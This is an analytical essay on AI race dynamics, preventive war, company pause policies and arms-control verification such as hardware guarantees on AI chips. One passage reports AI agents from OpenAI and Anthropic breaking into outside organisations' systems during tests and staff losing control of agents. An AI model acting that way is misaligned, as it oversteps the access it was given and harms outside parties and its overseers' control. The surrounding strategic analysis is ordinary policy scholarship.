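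Rendall and colleagues are more persuasive against those who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to make AI safe and allow Washington to negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The larger and more certain the American lead looks, the stronger China's reason not to wait. They also doubt that China is racing yet, and warn that American talk of a race could cause one. If so, the best time for the two countries to reassure each other is before either thinks it is about to lose.

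Pruet and his co-authors suspect that the present calm may be a "period of false stability". When nobody can tell whether AI will soon disrupt existing defences, costly preparations seem premature and governments do little. The calm could end suddenly if a lagging government saw one convincing demonstration and concluded that it had little time left.

### Attacks that states made and attacks they rejected

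Many historians think that German leaders were readier for war in 1914 because they expected Russia's growing army to be too strong for them within a few years, though others give this less weight. Since 1945, governments have repeatedly considered attacking a rival before it could acquire nuclear weapons or build more of them.

| Date | State considering an attack | Feared change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
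| 1950 | United States | A larger Soviet nuclear arsenal | Rejected preventive war |
| 1963–64 | United States | The first Chinese nuclear weapon | Raised the matter with Moscow, then decided against a strike |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | A larger Chinese arsenal | Asked how Washington would react, then did not attack |
| 1981 | Israel | An Iraqi reactor that might yield bomb material | Bombed the reactor |
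| 1994 | United States | North Korean plutonium for bombs | Prepared a strike, then negotiated |
| 2003 | United States | Suspected Iraqi weapons | Invaded |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's nuclear programme | Bombed nuclear sites |

The targets that states attacked had no nuclear weapons and could do the attacker only limited harm. The Soviet Union in 1950 already had a few atomic bombs and a very large army facing Western Europe, and American planners doubted that an atomic attack would force it to surrender. North Korea in 1994 could have bombarded Seoul with artillery. This pattern fits the models, in which a high d prevents an attack even when the shift is large.

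China in 1964 fits less neatly, because it had no nuclear weapons until its first test that October. The United States held back partly because of its judgement about Δ. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. The study still looks right about the small arsenal, but the United States now worries about a much larger one. A state lagging in AI would find this judgement harder, because it could not know in advance how much advantage a rival's next system would bring.

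*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) raises a different problem for the standard models, in which a rising state has every reason to keep the peace while its power grows. Germany and Japan, which the paper classifies as rising powers, went to war in the Second World War. A rising state can therefore be dangerous too, and an analyst who watches only the declining side may miss the more likely attacker.

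The risk of war between the superpowers may have been high even though no war occurred. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller Cold War conflicts did not become great-power wars because leaders constantly worked to contain them, and sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders could talk to each other, recognised each other's nuclear red lines, and usually had hours to decide. AI could shorten that time. The historical record is also short, and it includes no case in which a nuclear power believed that its rival was a year away from permanent dominance.

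### Reasons to wait

Nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason a shift in power might not tempt a state to attack. Since d measures losses relative to the prize, it can exceed one, because a state's largest cities are worth more to it than almost anything it could win. Even the winner would then lose more than it gained, so no shift in power makes attacking attractive. This protection lasts only while the victim can retaliate. If AI allowed an attacker to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's missiles, it would shift power and lower d at the same time. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts this would happen, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

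A limited attack is harder to rule out. Suppose the losses from nuclear war would be ten times the value of the prize, and a covert attack on a data centre has a 1 percent chance of starting one. The expected loss is then a tenth of the prize, about the same as in the cases that led to war above. At a 5 percent chance, it is half the prize, and the attack no longer looks worthwhile. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a few percentage points, so two careful governments could reach opposite decisions. Sabotage is tempting because its expected loss can be low, which also makes the threat behind MAIM believable.

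A lagging state may also be able to catch up by imitation. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of the prize every year for 20 years, for a total loss of 2. If the leader's AI advantage deprived the lagging state of 0.45 of the prize a year, the lagging state would lose 1.35 over three years, so waiting would be better than war. Over ten years it would lose 4.5, and war would look better. Preventive war is therefore much less of a worry if theft and copying quickly erode a lead than if the first state to reach superintelligence prevents all others from following.

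Allies can reduce the shift. If an alliance restored half of the 0.5 that the declining state expected to lose, the share of the first prize that state needed would fall from 1.08 to 0.86, which the rising state could concede. But alliances take time to form, and an ally without advanced AI may add little against a rival whose advantage is in AI.

The states can bargain over power itself as well as over the prize. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that when both sides have complete information and can negotiate over what makes them strong, shifts in power never lead to war. A rising state can accept a demilitarised zone or give up a weapons programme. In the two-period case, it could avoid war by reducing its gain from 0.5 to 0.4, which lowers the share its rival needs from 1.08 to 0.99. For AI, the two states would have to agree on something they could both measure, such as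 the number of chips. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that AGI might help states make binding commitments. That would remove the cause of the problem, but probably too late for the race that produced AGI.

Even without a bargain, a declining state has options between trust and war. *Hedging for Better Bets* examines a declining state that does not know whether the rising one is hostile. A hostile state can pretend to be friendly in order to grow undisturbed. If the declining state adopts limited containment even when the rising state seems friendly, the rising state gains less by pretending, and its friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the paper's model, this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift is large, and preventive war makes sense only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals conflict. Limits on chip exports might serve as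 such containment. But they are also meant to widen the leader's advantage, so a lagging state may treat them as evidence of hostile aims.

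## Whether a sudden shift makes race calculations obsolete

A safety-race calculation is a model or judgement of how much safety competing AI developers give up for speed. It can go out of date in three ways. In the first, only the numbers need replacing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an expert forecast that gives AI an even chance of outperforming people at all job tasks by 2060. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that puts a similar milestone at 2047. Anyone who used the older date can redo the calculation with the newer one.

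A sudden change can also reverse a model's result. In the same model, extra competitors may make a race more dangerous under some conditions and less dangerous under others. If the result reverses, advice based on the old conditions is wrong, even though the model is still valid.

Finally, the structure of the game may no longer fit. A model in which the race ends when one side wins cannot represent a rival who copies the winner the next day, whatever numbers the analyst uses.

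### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two states deciding whether to build a new weapon face a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to build alone, would next prefer that neither builds, then that both build, and would least like to hold back while the other builds. Each state then does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build even though both would have preferred that neither did.

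In a stag hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint even to being the only one to build. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who are each tempted to chase a hare they could catch alone. A state builds only if it fears that the other will. Either restraint or a race can last, depending on how much the two states trust each other.

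The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma to represent the view that states should race to AGI. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3, because theft, sabotage and distillation (training a model on a rival model's answers) would make a decisive lead hard to keep. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

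This is only just true when the value of racing alone, u, is 3. A state that expects its rival to hold back then does equally well either way, but it still does better by racing if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. The game becomes a stag hunt only when u falls below 3. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is then worth 3p and racing is worth pu + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above 1/(4 − u).

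| Value of racing alone (u) | Value of being left behind | Game | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 2.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Above 67% |
| 2 | 0 | Stag hunt | Above 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | Restraint is always better | None |

*Mutual restraint is worth 3 and a joint race 1. The values are invented, and only their order decides which game it is.*

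A shift in cost or survivability changes these values. If rivals can quickly copy or sabotage a leading project, u falls. If one state's costs fall so far that its lead would last, u rises, and a stag hunt can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. The survivability of nuclear forces affects the value of being left behind. A state has less to fear from coming second if its second-strike force is safe from anything its rival's AI can do. If a new sensor exposes that force, coming second becomes much worse, and the state needs far more trust before it can hold back.

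Both games also leave out AI's civilian uses unless the analyst includes them in the payoffs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI has uses throughout the economy.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The two games treat safety as a yes-or-no choice, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats it as a matter of degree. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability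 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ, the largest lead a team can have from skill alone, determines whether skill or recklessness matters more. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 4, the most capable team can lead the weakest by 4. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all.

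Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

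s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is above one.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are more careful than weak ones. In equilibrium, each team chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at one. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, which is just low enough that the second team would gain nothing by taking more risks to overtake it.

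| What each team knows | µ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| No team's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
| Every team's capability | 4 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

*Chance of disaster when e is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

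Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues show this by comparing two teams with five, but the benefit does not last as more teams join. When µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 4, the risk falls to about 3 percent with three or four teams and then climbs to 34 percent with ten, because more competition makes even fairly strong teams neglect safety.

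Their more surprising result is that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now compare their models on public tests every few weeks, so the cases in which teams know more describe 2026 better. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on µ and e. When µ is large, knowing everyone's is more dangerous, because the race is then risky whenever the top two teams are close, whereas if teams know only their own capability, it is risky only when all of them are weak.

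### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalise it for two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A side with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 percent when it is 10, and 99 percent when it is 50.

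More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because extra speed does more to improve a state's chances and so gives it more reason to sacrifice safety. Decisiveness also changes the effect of secrecy. With openness, two states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. *Racing to the Precipice* warns that information can increase the danger, but this effect reverses if luck plays a large enough part.

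Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so safety falls. If the two states contribute almost equally to the risk, a highly decisive race can become extremely dangerous even at low enmity.

The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its mathematics. It offers one case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. The paper argues that American leaders rushed to build intercontinental missiles because the Air Force privately believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after its leaders knew they were ahead.

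The atomic bomb better illustrates the claim that a race becomes more dangerous once researchers know what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready. The United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. However, the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which raised enmity.

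### A laggard with something to gamble on

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. Two states learn about a technology in three steps, and in each period either may move up a step. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The technology is free of risk only at the top step. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

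The laggard's choice explains most of their results. In a simplified version, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability d and ends the race, by winning or by disaster, with probability f. It escapes the loss e with probability f and suffers a disaster with probability d, so it gambles if

e × f > d

With f at 0.5 and d at 0.11, a laggard gambles whenever enmity is above 0.22. If its technology is so poor that f is only 0.12, it gambles only when enmity is above about 0.92.

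In the full model, a waiting laggard may also catch up, but the outcome still depends on the same product of enmity and performance. When this product is high, an uneven race is more dangerous than a close one, because a laggard that catches up can achieve the same performance more safely. At intermediate values a close race is more dangerous, and when the product is low enough nobody takes risks. Hatz summarises the work as showing that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, which leaves out the case of a capable and hostile laggard.

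They also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. If the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, neither state deploys it. If engineers reduce that risk to just under 17 percent, both states deploy it at every stage of the race, and the total risk jumps. The total risk falls again only if engineers make the technology safer still. Lower enmity never raises the risk.

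### If frontier capability becomes cheap to copy

The price of a fixed AI capability has been falling fast, while the cost of reaching the frontier has been rising. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of running a model good enough to reach a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, it grows about eightyfold in five years. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

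In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025 it estimated the gap at about three months, though it used a different measure. Open models were still behind in September 2026, when the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on an index kept by Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5 from the American company Anthropic, scored 58.

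The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model showed how easily people can misjudge the price of entry. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many reports put the cost of its technology at about $5.6 million, and the chip-maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. The figure came from DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, V3, on which it built R1. It covered 2.8 million processor-hours at an assumed $2 each, and DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, later estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in processors. In September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000. The final steps were cheap, but a newcomer repeating the whole achievement would have needed perhaps ninety times the $5.6 million,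 a sum that far fewer competitors can raise.

None of the three race models includes a price, so cheap copying can affect their results only through other terms, most obviously n, the number of competitors. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but n should include only those that might plausibly come first. If copying raises n from two to ten, the risk rises in every row of the table above.

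Copying also makes winning less valuable, which lowers enmity (e). When nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends only on e × n, so five times as many teams with a fifth of the enmity are as safe as before. When every team's capability is public and µ is 1, going from two teams to five while e falls from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the risk from 42 to 39 percent. A race with more teams can therefore be less dangerous if losers can soon copy the winner.

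A more serious problem is the assumption that chance sets each team's capability separately. Teams that start from the same published weights are nearly equal. If they know this, Δ is close to zero, and so is the leader's safety. At an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.04 cuts the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.08. The model of Stafford and colleagues can give the opposite result, because copying may turn a reckless laggard into an equal that can wait. In their version with three states, an even race is safest when enmity is high and even the weaker technology works well. If enmity is low or the weaker technology works poorly, a race with one leader and two laggards is safest.

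The models cannot represent the danger from many developers holding the same capability after the race is over. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking an unsafe system for a safe one and releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious actor can determine the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modeling this danger by counting the loser's tests, but they consider only two states.

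Falling prices make last year's AI capabilities widely available, but they do not necessarily bring many developers to the frontier, because next year's capabilities get more expensive. Race models remain relevant to the few developers who can pay for the next AI system. They are a poor guide to capabilities that are already dangerous at last year's level.

### If only one side's costs fall

Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs mainly for the leading state. In a race model, this would give the leader higher capability and a wider lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, public knowledge of that lead makes the race safer because the leader can be more cautious and still win.

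But a wider gap may also make losing worse. If the gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. A lead that comes from permanently lower costs could easily make losing worse, because the loser could not expect to catch up.

Stafford and colleagues find the opposite of this reassuring result when the laggard is hostile and still capable. The results differ because in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can cause a disaster, and a laggard that knows it is beaten has no reason to take risks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can deploy an inferior system before the leader finishes. Which model applies depends on whether a second-rate military AI capability could still win something important. It perhaps could for a cyberattack, but probably not for a constellation of space interceptors, which is useful only when nearly complete.

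Secrecy makes a sudden change harder to model. A laggard that knows only its own capability does not react when the leader's costs fall, because it cannot see the fall. Real governments suspect hidden changes and often guess wrong, as the Air Force did about Soviet missiles, but the models assume that everyone knows the true range of possible capabilities.

The models also leave out two of the laggard's most important options, preventive attack and quitting the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they fix both the budgets and the list of competitors, so the laggard cannot quit. But a sudden rise in relative costs might drive the laggard out of the race and end the danger the model predicts.

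A bargain that has prevented a race may fail when the gap between leader and laggard changes. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### If AI projects become easy to sabotage

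Critics and supporters of MAIM both recognise that easy sabotage makes a lead less valuable. In the race models, this should reduce enmity, because a rival that finishes first may not keep its advantage for long. It should also reduce decisiveness, because the fastest project may not survive to win. Both changes favour safety. In all three models, lower enmity never increases risk, and this is the finding most likely to hold if the technology changes.

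This depends, however, on each side being able to sabotage the other. If only the leader can, sabotage protects its lead. Racing alone then becomes more valuable, and the states move back towards the prisoner's dilemma.

A leader that might lose its lead also has a reason to hurry. Suppose it can deploy a system now with a 20 percent risk of disaster, or spend a year reducing the risk to 10 percent. It values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and the rival would also run a 10 percent risk. Deploying now is worth 0.8. If h is the chance of losing the lead during the year, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − h) + 0.45 × h. The leader waits only if h is below about 22 percent. Stafford and colleagues expect a similar effect if cyber-espionage makes secrets impossible to keep, because a state with a temporary advantage would take greater risks to exploit it.

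These models have no term for the sabotage itself. A saboteur who corrupts a training run might make the resulting system less safe without anyone noticing, and might also start a war. An analyst who only lowered e and m would count the benefits of sabotage and ignore both dangers.

### Anthropic's pause condition

Companies also weigh safety against the race with their competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

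The condition resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a team without a lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's policy does not go that far, because it still requires risk reports and safety plans. The condition is reasonable if rivals would carry on regardless, since a company that stopped while level with them might let someone less careful take the lead. The case for it is weak if the rivals would have stopped too.

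A sudden loss of its lead would remove a company's reason to pause, but the danger would remain. In a hypothetical case, a company will pause only while it is at least three months ahead of its rivals. It is six months ahead when it finds that its new model needs five months of safety work. If it loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses, the condition lapses after three months, with two months of work left. If a rival releases an equally good model in the first week, the condition lapses at once.

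If every leading company adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when they were evenly matched. That is also when public knowledge of their capabilities makes cutting corners most tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that testing a model for danger loses much of its value if the developer cannot stop after a bad result.

Leads can also change within weeks. On 7 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's two newest models held the top two places. Neither company could be sure what unreleased models the other had.

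OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its work that summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt to some training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI suspended most work in which its most capable models use outside tools. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

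OpenAI thus paused when it had no clear public lead, which a rule based only on the gap would not predict. The most likely explanation is that the incidents threatened OpenAI itself, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. A senator opened an inquiry into the company, and its own staff had lost control of its agents. Stafford and colleagues find that when the harm falls mainly on whoever deploys the technology, racers have one less reason to hurry, because nobody needs to finish first to prevent a rival's disaster. But most of these pauses were short or partial. They show that companies will accept a delay of a few weeks after a frightening incident, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

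Some company leaders also began to call for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

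Such statements can help in a stag hunt by raising each company's confidence that the others will hold back. They mean much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where even a company that intends to race gains by persuading its rivals to slow down. Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to the evaluators, who need not slow it down much. Evaluators could later make a promise to slow down more believable, because they could report whether a company had kept it. Their reports would have to avoid revealing how close the companies are to each other, since Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge makes a highly decisive race more dangerous.

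A joint pause must also allow for developers who do not join it. If open-weight developers were still about three months behind and kept up their pace, a pause of more than three months would erase the leaders' lead. But these developers learn partly from the leaders' published work and from the outputs of the leaders' models, so a pause at the frontier would probably slow them too.

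## Arms-control agreements under technological change

An arms-control agreement sets a legal limit based on a calculation about weapons. Suppose two states agree to keep 400 warheads each, which is enough to deter an attack if a quarter would survive it. If a new sensor then cuts the surviving share to a tenth, each state needs 800, as in the earlier example. The limit that once made both states safer would now stop them from restoring their deterrents. Drafters have tried to prevent this with clauses that adjust the limits, require new talks or let a state leave.

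### Release clauses in the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the largest naval powers. The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. Article XXI provided for a conference after eight years, "in view of possible technical and scientific developments".

The London treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy stayed outside these limits, which worried Britain. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, therefore let a party exceed its limits if it judged that an outsider's new ships had "materially affected" its security. That party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then add ships in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

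By then Japan had announced that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed another treaty in 1936, limiting new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them to avoid delaying its ships.

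A separate clause covered larger ships built by countries outside the treaty. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to assure them that it was not building such ships. Japan declined, and in June they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The clause let them respond without proof of what Japan was building, while keeping some limits on each other. But they underestimated the size of Japan's ships. The battleship Yamato, laid down in 1937, displaced over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. It entered service in December 1941, 14 months before Iowa, the first American battleship built to the higher limit.

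Differences in battleship size mattered less than expected, because carrier aircraft could sink any battleship, as they sank Yamato in 1945. The release clauses depended on displacement and gun calibre, so they could correct for a bigger battleship but not for a weapon that made all battleships less valuable.

### Agreed Statement D

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with defences made of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Its negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might one day replace these. Agreed Statement D, an understanding attached to the treaty, covered defences "based on other physical principles". If either side created such a system, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it in a joint commission and agree them by amending the treaty. Neither side could deploy the system until they agreed, whereas a party to the 1936 naval treaty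 could answer a new kind of ship without anyone's permission.

The dispute over the ABM Treaty's meaning began when Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative required tests of new devices in space. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based defences. In October 1985 the administration announced that this ban covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that if Article V had already covered lasers, Statement D, which dealt with future technologies, would have been unnecessary. He concluded that Statement D alone governed the new devices and that it restricted only their deployment.

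Critics pointed out that the treaty defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The word "currently" suggested that the definition also covered whatever might replace them. Statement D still had a purpose on this reading, because it stopped either side from adding lasers to the few fixed land-based defences that the treaty allowed. Senator Sam Nunn examined the ratification record and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the stricter reading. Most of the American negotiators agreed with him, though one of them, Paul Nitze, came to support Sofaer.

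The critics seem to have had the stronger textual argument, and their reading prevailed in practice. The administration insisted that its own reading was correct but kept its tests within the stricter one. Congress withheld money for tests that went further, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

The negotiators foresaw the technology but left room for doubt about the stage at which the ban began. That stage determines how much warning a rival gets. If a state may test freely, it can finish everything except deployment while the agreement is still in force. That leaves its rival only the deployment period to respond.

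### The American withdrawal of 2002

Article XV of the ABM Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. He cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and did not claim that a breakthrough had changed what defences could do against Russia. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

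The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, much less time than Russia would have needed to design a new missile. The short notice did little harm, because the United States placed its first interceptors in Alaska only in 2004 and eventually deployed just 44, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia had more warning than the treaty required because interceptors take years to build. A rival might not have that extra time with AI software, which a state might be able to prepare in secret and activate the day its notice expired.

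### After New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. No treaty now limits either country's long-range nuclear forces. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to replace New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal is large enough, given China's nuclear build-up.

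Those doubts make a simple renewal difficult. Under equal limits of 1,550 warheads, each of three nuclear powers would face 3,100 if the other two combined. If each insisted on matching its rivals' combined total, no set of limits could satisfy all three. Equal limits could work only if each state cared about how many of its own warheads would survive and reach their targets, whatever its rivals' total.

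In a November 2026 paper, Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the treaties of the superpower era to three nuclear peers. It proposes using the current interest in AI safety to make progress on nuclear risk, and it is starting a project to identify near- and longer-term measures, which would have to be acceptable to Beijing and to different political leaders in Washington. The paper argues that diplomacy can keep up with AI because, as Horowitz points out, armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement reached now would still apply to capabilities that are taking shape. This is less true of cyberattack, which armed forces can adopt quickly. The paper adds that commercial developers' testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

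The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more specific proposals from two specialists. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants the United States and China to let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would bar AI from deciding independently whether to use nuclear weapons, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different practices. Such rules do not depend on how many missiles a state has or how well it can hide them, so a new sensor would not make them obsolete. But they are hard to verify because they concern what software may do.

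### Limits built into AI chips

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to tell banned weapons from permitted ones, but no instrument can do this for AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

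*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a means of verification into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, through which all its data and instructions would pass. This processor could certify, for example, that training a model had taken less than a stated amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking any large training run that lacked the required approval of several states. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip working. The proposal still depends on unsolved engineering problems, including how to build an enclosure that can resist a determined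 government.

A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes seven ways states could use such chips to guarantee that no state's AI gets far enough ahead to upset the balance of power. One is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew its operating licences. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto rarely, mainly as a bargaining tool for whoever is behind, and compare it to a less explosive version of MAIM. But a government would hardly let its enemy control computers it needed in a war. It would probably insist on exempting its military chips, which would leave a large stock outside the scheme.

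| Guarantee | If training needs far less computing | If a state trains on chips outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on a model's size, data or computing | Weakens until states lower the caps | Fails for that model |
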